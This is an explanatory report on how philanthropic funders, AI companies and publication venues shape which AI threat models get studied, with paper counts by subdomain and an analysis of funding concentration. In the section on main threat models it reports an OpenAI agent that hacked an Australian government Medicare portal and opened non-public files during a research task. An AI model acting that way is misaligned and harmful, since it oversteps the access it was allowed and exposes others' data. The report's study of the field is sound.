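# How funding sources and employers have steered which AI threat models get studied

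## What is a threat model, and who decides which ones get studied?

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, but they disagree about which harms to expect. They usually set out their expectations as threat models, which describe what kind of system could cause harm, through what steps, and with what result. Philanthropic foundations, AI companies, universities and governments pay for the research, and some threat models get much more study than others. In 2021 a reader of *My overview of the AI alignment landscape*, a survey of the field by the researcher Neel Nanda, asked him how money and people were divided among its branches. Nanda replied that the distribution was definitely not even. One of the costliest branches, work on aligning large language models, drew much of its money from companies like Google. It is harder to tell whether funders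 caused the unevenness or followed beliefs that researchers already held.

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah of DeepMind divides a threat model into a development model, which describes how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which describes how that system then leads to catastrophe. Researchers need the risk model to help them find safeguards, and the development model to make sure those safeguards fit the systems companies actually build. Shah thought the field still lacked compelling examples of either.

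### The main threat models

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and opened non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Not everyone would call this misalignment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reserve the word for harm that a system causes knowingly, against its developer's intent. They class harm that it causes unknowingly as a mistake, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it has no record that the line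 needs maintenance. Classifying the Medicare intrusion under their scheme would require knowing what the agent had registered about its permissions.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the system may work exactly as its makers designed it. A developer worried about misuse therefore concentrates on keeping bad actors away from dangerous capabilities.

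Structural risk is harm from how many AI systems, firms and institutions interact, with no single faulty system or malicious user. In 2017, many German petrol stations began letting algorithms set their prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports economists' finding that this raised margins by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally and by 28% in markets with two competitors. The algorithms seem to have learnt to keep prices high together, which served each station's owner well but made drivers pay more. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a comparable failure in a simulation. Between four and sixteen researchers each had their own AI agent, and all of them shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. Teams of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved only 30% of the best possible result, even though they could message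 one another, while a single agent serving all the users achieved 64%.

The case for treating such harms separately goes back at least to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They complained that analysts looked only at the last step before a harm, either the person who misused a system or the system that misbehaved. Their test is whether the danger would have remained if one person or one system had behaved differently. They applied this to the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Treating the crash as structural rather than as a technical accident means studying competition and liability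 law instead of working on the car. The choice of threat model therefore partly determines which experts are needed, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the machine learning engineers.

Four other threat models come up less often. Digital minds are AI systems that might have interests of their own, and the worry is that people will mistreat them, possibly a huge number of them. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state; *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists it as a pathway distinct from misuse and from competition between developers. Concentration of power would mean a small group using AI to take or keep control that once required the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and workers. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Brian Tomasik, who writes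 about reducing suffering, has argued that an AI system that pursues a slightly wrong version of human values could cause far more suffering than one that ignores them altogether.

There is no agreed list of AI threat models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys several rival schemes and calls the choice of categories "fairly subjective". The choice matters because newcomers and funders learn from these lists what the subject includes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the evidence for policymakers, gives about 26 pages to malicious use, 13 to malfunctions and 12 to systemic risks (labour market effects and risks to human autonomy). Its contents page has no heading for digital minds, concentration of power or s-risk.

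### Threat models and research agendas

A research agenda is a programme of work defined by its method or goal, and one agenda can serve several threat models. Interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is the clearest example. It might help against misalignment by revealing that a model gave a persuasive answer despite having internal information that the answer was false. Shah and colleagues suggest using it against misuse, through monitors that read a model's internal activations to catch people seeking dangerous capabilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* proposes using interpretability tools against structural risk, to work out the goals of systems that may be colluding. Funding interpretability does not by itself mean that a foundation has chosen among these three threat models, and readers cannot identify the threat model from a grant's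 title.

Threat models influence which projects researchers take up, and researchers sometimes document this. In November 2022, DeepMind's safety team published *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a review of threat models meant to help it generate and rank research projects. The team sorted the threat models by technical cause and by path to catastrophe, which was either one system seeking power or the interaction of many systems. Most of the threat models, including the one the team's own members agreed on, led to catastrophe through one power-seeking system. Part of the team's table was empty for catastrophes caused by interacting systems. The team wrote that it would be interesting to see someone fill this gap, and acknowledged that it had not analysed such cases very much.

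### Where a sponsor can affect the choice of subject

Ana, a hypothetical graduate, has read about the petrol stations and wants to study how AI agents collude. She starts with a fellowship, a few months of paid and supervised research. These programmes pair each fellow with an experienced mentor, and if no mentor works on collusion, Ana will probably pick a topic that one of them can supervise. Next she applies for a grant. Grantmakers cannot measure how much a project lowers the chance of a rare catastrophe, so they rely on indirect signs. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that those signs often depend on the grantmaker's own strategic views. If Ana's grantmaker expects the danger to come from one misaligned system, her proposal on collusion starts at a disadvantage.

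A job at an AI company would pay her far better and give her access to models and computing power that few outsiders have. She would also join a team, and the company decides which teams are hiring. If she stays outside, she depends on the models that companies sell or lend her, and collusion is expensive to simulate. In one experiment, Paliskara and colleagues ran a mock clinic with up to 52 agents at a time, usually repeating each scenario twenty times.

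Then she has to publish. A company may review her paper before release and hold it back. A university will want a peer-reviewed venue, but *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it; researchers release much of the newest work as preprints and blog posts. When she seeks promotion, a manager may reward work that helps to release a model, and a university committee may reward citations. Even if nobody forbids Ana to study collusion, she could be working on something else within a few years.

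The same pressures can also push a researcher towards a neglected subject. For example, an AI company's fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program, supported Paliskara and Namchittai's research on the structural risk of failing teams of agents. They had a co-author at the company.

### Steering and selection

A sponsor steers research when its money, jobs or rewards change what gets studied. It selects when it backs people who would have studied the same subject anyway. Suppose Ana studies misalignment on a foundation's money. Her list of publications wouldn't show whether the foundation steered her or selected her. It steered her if she would have worked on collusion without the grant. It selected her if she had already concluded that misalignment was the greater danger and the foundation backed her for that reason.

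Grantmakers in AI safety already consider a closely related problem, which is how to estimate the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, who receives a grant. Without it, Bob might have received the money, Alice might have turned to another subject, or ten other teams might have found her results. The difference is hard to estimate even for well-known grants. The foundation Open Philanthropy once made a large grant to OpenAI, and critics say that it sped up AI development. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given the foundation some influence over safety.

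Selecting which researchers to fund can also steer a whole field, even if it changes nobody's mind. If a foundation funds only people who already worry about misalignment, those who worry about collusion may run out of money and leave, so that after ten years the field has fewer of them. The foundation would have shifted the balance of subjects across the field just by selecting people for interests they already had. Asking current researchers why they chose their subject would not reveal this, because it would miss the people who left.

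### How the sponsors arrived

Before 2015 a few small institutes, funded largely by private donations, did much of the work on extreme risks from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Its staff turned to the dangers in 2005. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in the same decade. Both groups thought it extremely difficult to align a powerful AI system with human values, so misalignment was a central concern well before the field received large sums. In 2015 Elon Musk gave money to the new Future of Life Institute and helped to found OpenAI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy began a programme on AI risk under Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, soon became the field's main grantmaker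 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Campos and Schiff write that its funding allowed it to express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels.

AI companies built safety teams in the same period. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led the one at OpenAI for a time, and the company's early safety work favoured experiments. Amodei later left to start Anthropic, and Christiano to start a research non-profit. Campos and Schiff describe Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky as representing a new outlook, less pessimistic than MIRI's, on which AI would improve gradually and researchers could learn as they went. Karnofsky was directing the largest grants while Amodei and Christiano were leading company research, so the ideas and the money arrived together, and it is hard to tell which influenced the other. Governments set up their own institutes later. Britain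 opened its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the United States set up one inside its national standards agency.

### Narrowing the field, or backing it early

One reading of this history is that sponsors have narrowed the field, because a few grantmakers and companies, many of whose staff know one another, decide which dangers get studied. Critics have described AI safety as a "near-monoculture". Companies also have reason to prefer problems that they can solve by engineering. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their paper because these are much harder for an AI developer to address and often need new norms or institutions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) classed no company paper as mainly about multi-agent safety, but cautioned that publications understate the companies' interest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh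 describe AI safety as competing for attention and funding with AI ethics, a neighbouring field that has long studied injustice and other tangible harms.

On the opposite reading, sponsors backed the most serious risks when few others would. The first funders paid people even though there were no university programmes, credentials or track records to judge them by. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which work on severe harms has to begin before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities behind them. That makes the work hard to justify in an ordinary research application. The field would also be concentrated if donors and researchers had ranked the dangers honestly and started with the worst. In that case, leaving structural risks to governments and social scientists might be a sensible division of labour.

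Allan Dafoe's career fits either reading. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for attention to structural risk and thanked OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute for institutional support, so an AI company and a research institute concerned with extreme risks supported a criticism of prevailing habits. By 2025 Dafoe was at Google DeepMind, and he co-wrote the paper that put structural risks out of scope. His employer's interests may have influenced that decision, or the subject may simply not have belonged in a paper about engineering.

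## Which risks does published AI safety research cover?

To judge whether sponsors have narrowed AI safety research, one first needs to know what researchers publish. Several groups have tried to count these publications, but their results differ widely, mostly because they define AI safety differently.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) is one of the most detailed counts. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it in a single category: AI safety, truthfulness, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety category was meant for work on misalignment and on the most advanced models, so a study of racial bias in hiring software would normally go under ethics and fairness.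 The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety, then assigned each of these to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to it. The study also separately searched the full texts for authors' affiliations and for funders named in the acknowledgements.

In 2019 the conferences accepted nine safety papers, 0.3% of all the papers they accepted. The share was 1.5% in 2023, when they accepted 101 safety papers, and rose to 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, which accepted 999 safety papers, because the count closed before NeurIPS. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the totals below mostly describe those two years. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations that the compilers tracked.

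| Subdomain | Usual meaning | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Keeping models reliable when someone tampers with their inputs | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
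| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers against harmful requests and answers | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could, for example, help to build a weapon | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watching a running model for signs of trouble | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Harm that arises when several AI systems interact | 45 | 1.9% |
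| Scheming and deception | AI systems hiding their aims or misleading people | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Limiting the harm that a misaligned model could do | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predicting the course of AI and planning for it | 8 | 0.3% |
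| Model organisms | Models deliberately trained to show a dangerous trait | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | AI's contribution to biological threats | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | The possible interests of AI systems themselves | 2 | 0.1% |

The four largest subdomains make up 73% of the papers. The mix has changed over time, although the early years are hard to interpret. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and scheming and deception started with almost no papers.

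*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) describes a different change, away from understanding models and towards attacking and constraining language models. To find out whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities, Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were about safety. The two accounts may conflict because they use different boundaries between safety and ordinary reliability. The three conferences in the other count also accepted only 105 safety papers between 2020 and 2022, so reclassifying about two dozen could change which subdomain led.

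Interpretability was already prominent before the recent boom. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found that, in papers published up to 2019, interpretability and explainable AI together contributed more to the field's growth than any other subject. They attributed the growth of several other busy subfields, including adversarial robustness, mainly to near-term applications in areas such as transport and medicine.

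### Why a count of methods is not a count of threat models

The table has no row for misalignment because most of its rows describe methods. Any estimate of how much work at the three conferences deals with misalignment therefore depends on which rows the reader adds up.

People commonly justify research in eight subdomains by the danger of misalignment: interpretability, alignment training, scalable oversight, monitoring, agent foundations, scheming, model organisms and control. A generous count of misalignment research includes all eight, which together have 1,406 papers, or 60% of the total. A strict count includes only the 48 papers (2%) on scheming, model organisms and control, where that danger is usually the reason for doing the work at all.

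The 60% figure means that most safety papers at these conferences belong to lines of work that could help against misalignment, but not that most of their authors were worried about it. A technique that makes a chatbot follow instructions more closely counts as alignment training whether its inventor feared a hostile AI system or wanted to sell a better chatbot.

The 2% figure is evidence that very few of the papers study scheming systems directly, but not that researchers neglect misalignment, since many people who work on interpretability or oversight may regard their work as preparation for such systems. Silva and Oduro draw too broad a conclusion from a similar count when they put research on catastrophic risk at 1.3% of the field's output. They count only the papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk, which are 28 of their 2,182. But their definition of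 safety includes work on aligning and interpreting highly capable systems to prevent catastrophe, so some of the 761 interpretability papers presumably belong in the catastrophic-risk total too.

The generous sum for misalignment across Silva and Oduro's subdomains is 1,346 papers (62%), and the strict sum is 19 (0.9%). These results closely match the three-conference count, but the match supports them less than it seems to. Both counts used similar lists of subdomains, models from the same DeepSeek family and many of the same conferences, so they probably share many mistakes.

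Papers on misuse are just as hard to count. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for 841 papers, or 36% of the three-conference count. A strict count that includes only biorisk, the category most plainly about a particular danger, has three. It is also unclear whether misuse or misalignment has more papers. Adding dangerous-capability evaluations to the strict count of misuse raises it to 58, above the 48 for misalignment. But those evaluations are relevant to both risks, because a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it acts against its developer's wishes.

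Few papers cover structural risk on either approach. Multi-agent safety has 45 papers, and adding policy and strategy brings the total to 79, or 3.4%. This finding is firmer than a ranking of misalignment and misuse, though it still depends on giving each paper only one label. Suppose Ana, the graduate who wants to study collusion between AI agents, used interpretability to catch two agents colluding. If the model labeled her paper "interpretability" rather than "multi-agent safety", the generous count would put it under misalignment instead of structural risk.

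The table also has no row for gradual disempowerment, concentration of power or s-risk. A paper on one of these might be classified under policy and governance, under ethics and fairness, or outside safety, so the count can't be used to estimate how much work exists on them.

Better labels would only partly help. Silva and Oduro found that 37% of safety papers described no harm in their abstracts, so readers have to guess the threat model. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* omits a score its researchers wanted to include, for each paper's relevance to existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), because language models judged it poorly and people's own judgements sometimes contradicted one another.

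### Wider definitions of safety

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts far more safety research in *Still a drop in the bucket*, about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023. That was only about 2% of all AI research, even after growth of 312% over the period. ETO's count is larger partly because it searched a very large collection of scholarly literature rather than a few conferences, and partly because it used a much broader definition of safety research.

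ETO defines safety research as work that tries to make AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This includes research on alignment, monitoring, explainability, unwanted bias, and ways of building a particular idea of fairness into a system. A paper on how to stop a credit-scoring program from discriminating illegally would count as safety research under this definition, but would normally fall under ethics in the three-conference count and in Silva and Oduro's. Only eight of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers mention race. They acknowledge that this is partly a result of their method, because the model was instructed to classify most research on social bias as ethics.

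ETO's definition of AI safety research is narrow on structural risk, although ETO calls it broad. It includes only side effects that follow directly from what a deployed system does. ETO says an article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government would not count. Most public policy research is also unlikely to qualify. These rules are part of the reason the 45,000 articles include a great deal about fairness and explainability and very little about slow changes in politics or the economy.

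In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found a similarly broad range of risks by reading papers. They searched two scholarly databases for work on AI whose title, abstract or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 well-known safety papers to catch influential work that the databases missed. After screening more than 2,700 results, they kept 383 papers and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed.

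The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a reliable image classifier when some of the training examples are mislabelled. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh called the smallest group "undesirable behaviour", and it included work on systems that tamper with their own reward signals and papers on superintelligent AI. They argued from this breakdown that AI safety is much wider than preventing existential risk and continues the older tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation.

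The review shows that a large body of peer-reviewed work on safe AI has little to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about what self-described AI safety researchers study. The search was bound to find many papers on noisy data because "robust" is a common word in statistics. The review also left out online forums, where many researchers who worry about existential risk publish, and its search ended in November 2023, before safety papers multiplied at the big conferences.

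A later study by the same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, comes closer to counting threat models. It compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences. One of the researchers read each title and abstract and assigned up to three specific risks. Instrumental goals received 120 labels. These are aims, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, that would help a system achieve almost any other goal. Accumulative systemic risks, which build up across society, received 114. Cyberattacks received 40, the design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons 21, political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups 20, and AI welfare three.

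On these labels, structural risk looks nearly as well studied as one of the central worries about misalignment, though it looked far smaller in the three-conference table. Half of the papers came from ethics conferences, which may account for many of the systemic labels, and the labels rest on one person's reading. Still, the comparison suggests that a subject scarce in AI safety can have a literature elsewhere, even if sponsors of AI safety leave it alone. For example, the ethics labels include 75 for corporate capture of governance and regulation, a subject close to concentration of power.

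Some of the categories in these counts come from sponsors. Before ETO's count, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tracked only three kinds of safety research: robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what people want instead of specifying it in advance). CSET took this division from a 2018 post by DeepMind's safety researchers and from a list of example topics for Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship. Juric and colleagues used the same post to organise their technical subfields. *AI Safety for Everyone* also based its risk types on a DeepMind scheme, and Silva and Oduro adapted some subdomains from a research agenda by Anthropic's alignment team.

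Borrowing categories from companies and funders makes it harder to test for a sponsor's influence. A subject that never appeared in a company's agenda is less likely to get its own category, and a count without that category can't show how little research the subject receives. The borrowing isn't improper, since companies and funders wrote some of the clearest descriptions of the field, and CSET stated that its three categories were not exhaustive.

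### Preprints and forum posts

Much AI safety research never reaches a conference. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, a yearly guide to who is working on what, tries to include it. For the 2025 edition, which covers the year to 30 November 2025, the compilers searched for preprints that used terms such as "AI safety" or "AI alignment", followed the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and went through posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where many of these researchers publish. They used a language model to filter more than 3,000 links for relevance, then checked and sorted what remained by hand. The review has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024. According to its *Methodology* page, the number rose partly because the field had grown and partly because the compilers "looked harder".

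Some subjects look much less neglected in the review than at the three conferences. The review lists 22 outputs on control for that one year, while the conferences accepted nine papers on control in eight years. Researchers mostly publish work on control elsewhere, so the conference papers alone greatly understate how many people work on it. The review also lists a dozen outputs on the theory of aligning several AI systems with one another and a dozen on tools for doing so.

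The review can't be used this way for other threat models, because its compilers limited it to technical work on the safety of very capable general-purpose AI. They deliberately left out misuse, policy, indirect risk and AI rights. The lack of a section on digital minds, for example, is not evidence of how many people study them. Policy papers have a small row in the three-conference table, but the review has none.

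The review sorts its links into about 70 research agendas, a unit the compilers acknowledge is loose. An agenda may consist of people who use similar methods, share an aim, or gather around the same leaders. The compilers also admit that they mostly found "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. A researcher who spent the year trying to turn a vague worry about gradual disempowerment into a testable question might have nothing to list.

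The compilers estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year, but the number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025. Both figures could be right if the dedicated safety community is growing steadily while many other machine learning researchers take up safety subjects. That would fit the finding that most of the new conference papers come from outside the safety organisations. If so, the mix of safety papers at the conferences increasingly reflects the interests of machine learning researchers in general, including people no safety funder has ever supported.

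### Errors in the counts

A language model that sees only a paper's title and abstract will misclassify some papers. To test for this, Silva and Oduro had a second model, Gemma 4, repeat part of the work. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research, and on 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was important enough to the paper for it to count. Most papers passed this second test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. On a measure that corrects for chance, their agreement was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect. When the models disagreed on the second test, a human reader sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases.

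Such errors matter most for topics with few papers. If the three-conference count missed five papers on control, the true number would be 14 instead of nine, while five more papers would barely change the interpretability total. The counts are reliable enough to show that control, biorisk and AI welfare were rare at the conferences, but not to rank them against one another.

The conferences also give an incomplete picture of what researchers attempt. They reject 70% to 80% of submissions, and the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. A subject may therefore be rare in the count because few people work on it, because they prefer to publish elsewhere, or because reviewers reject their papers. A sponsor could be responsible for how few people work on a subject, but has much less influence over which papers reviewers reject.

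Collecting papers by following citations introduces a different bias. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 database, began with about 350 papers that an AI model had found. Its compiler then gathered roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of those papers and had the model decide which were about safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers. The compiler acknowledges that it favours subjects close to the original 350 and under-represents blog posts. It could entirely miss a small group of researchers who rarely cite the best-known safety papers.

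Some safety research never leaves the organisation that did it. Juric and colleagues found few papers on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, or on interruptibility, meaning whether people can safely stop a system. They suggested that some organisations might be withholding research on such long-term subjects, and noted that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. Companies may also hold back safety work, especially on misuse, since publishing full details of their safeguards would help people get around them.

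## Who pays for AI safety research outside the companies?

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, but only about one in twenty safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences acknowledges its support.

Manifund, an online platform where people post projects and donors fund them in public, has compiled two records of this funding. Trace, a database of individual grants, opened in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* reported that it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of current funders, reported that Trace had grown to $3.5 billion and 4,900 grants by 1 November. The money had risen by a quarter and the number of grants by less than a tenth, so a few large grants or revised estimates probably account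 for most of the increase.

Trace lets users break down funding by cause area, but the breakdown is a poor guide to which threat models get funded. Manifund warns that AI did most of the tagging and that the tags may be inaccurate. The database also includes many animal welfare grants because Manifund copied the records of Coefficient Giving and of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds. Even accurate tags wouldn't show how funding divides among threat models, since an interpretability grant can serve several at once.

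### The main funders

The bulletin compares 13 funders. Where a funder also supports other causes, Manifund tries to count only the money for AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated interests in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Biological and cyber resilience, model safety, effects on young people |
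| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advises large donors and runs its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly existential risk |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Whatever its donors and evaluators choose |
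| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Academic research |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | New people and projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10m | Loss of control, weapons, power concentration, gradual social effects |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Whatever its donors and part-time grantmakers choose |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Early-stage technical and governance work |

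At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, part-time recommenders assess applications, and donors then pay for the grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was its funder until Dustin Moskovitz joined him in 2026. In 2025 the recommenders chose 88 grants worth $34.3 million. By one outside tally, about $29 million of this went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. The main round of 2026 totalled $63.1 million across 115 grants, with Tallinn paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29 million.

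The fund's organisers divided that round into three tracks and expected the Freedom track to distribute between $2 million and $4 million. It distributed $31.2 million, about half of the round. Tallinn wants to support technical work such as safety specifications, but many of his priorities, including liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, aren't research in the usual sense.

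The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026. The older fund was small but important to people without institutional backing. Through 2024 it gave away $5 million to $6 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to $150,000. In 2025 it recorded only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million.

Some newer or fast-growing donors want to fund subjects that rarely appear in the conference papers. Macroscopic lists AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. GTR, which the German investor Jan Beckers backs, lists power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, is working with Macroscopic on a call worth about $10 million. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* asks for projects on how countries other than the United States and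 China can help make AI safe. But GTR's whole budget is only about 0.5 per cent of what Manifund expects the 13 funders to give in 2026.

Ana, with her project on collusion, would also have trouble reaching most of these funders. Only six of the 13 take general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Macroscopic has named her subject as an interest, but it finds most of its grants through its own research and doesn't respond to most proposals. Coefficient Giving also finds most of its grants itself, but it does publish calls. For example, its *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to start ambitious safety initiatives, and its AI governance *Request for Proposals* covers work that reduces catastrophic risks.

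Grantmakers looking for projects tend to find the ones near them. *Regranting in 2026*, which argues for giving money to many part-time grantmakers, points out that each grantmaker's networks, location and expertise limit which projects they notice. If nobody at the large funders knows people who work on collusion, a researcher in that area may go unfunded without ever being turned down.

### Why the totals differ

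Some funding totals count pledges and others count payments. Manifund expects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list. Beckers has promised GTR €50 million over three to seven years. Macroscopic says it will give up to $100 million.

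Other entries are guesses. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which moves quickly to fill urgent gaps, publishes no yearly figures. Manifund compiled both Trace, which estimates $25 million for 2026, and the bulletin, which gives $40 million based on private communications. Trace itemises grants for only 9% of the money it attributes to the fund.

Public databases also miss a lot of funding. By autumn 2026, the two Coefficient Giving funds that Manifund counts listed grants worth about $287 million for the year. But Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $352 million in August alone. The missing grants include $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. The public record of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, lacks about 123 grants and $4.9 million out of a lifetime total of $35.5 million.

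The same money is sometimes counted twice, because some grantmakers fund others. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, which began as a training organisation and now also makes grants. The Long-Term Future Fund put roughly $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons. Manifund acknowledges such overlaps but doesn't think they change the overall picture much.

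The totals also cover different kinds of work. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). Manifund's figure for 2025, $409 million, is higher because it adds up two whole funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general. Both figures include more than research, since money for AI safety also pays for advocacy, courses, events and media. A reader who treats all of it as research spending will overestimate how much reaches people like Ana.

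Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, roughly what Manifund's funders gave in 2025, after Coefficient Giving had doubled its commitments. Coefficient Giving presumably counted donors that the bulletin leaves out.

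### How concentrated is the money?

Despite these problems, the bulletin's figures allow a rough calculation. The amounts for 2025 add up to $566.2 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72%.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of every participant's squared share. The index is 1 when a single funder gives everything and falls towards 0 as the money spreads across many small funders. For 2025, with the funders in order of size, it comes to:

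0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + 0.026² + 0.018² + 0.011² + 0.002² ≈ 0.54

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. For 2025 that number is 1.8, so philanthropic funding for AI safety was about as concentrated as if two funders had each given half.

The expected amounts for 2026 add up to $1,852 million. Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54% and the concentration index falls to 0.33, the value it would have if three funders gave equal amounts. But this drop depends heavily on promised money. Without the OpenAI Foundation, which has yet to publish its safety grants, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

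The 2025 result is less sensitive to what is counted. No figure is available for Astralis that year, but it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and adding $30 million for it would lower Coefficient Giving's share only to 69%. Leaving out the fund for catastrophic risks in general would lower it to 67%.

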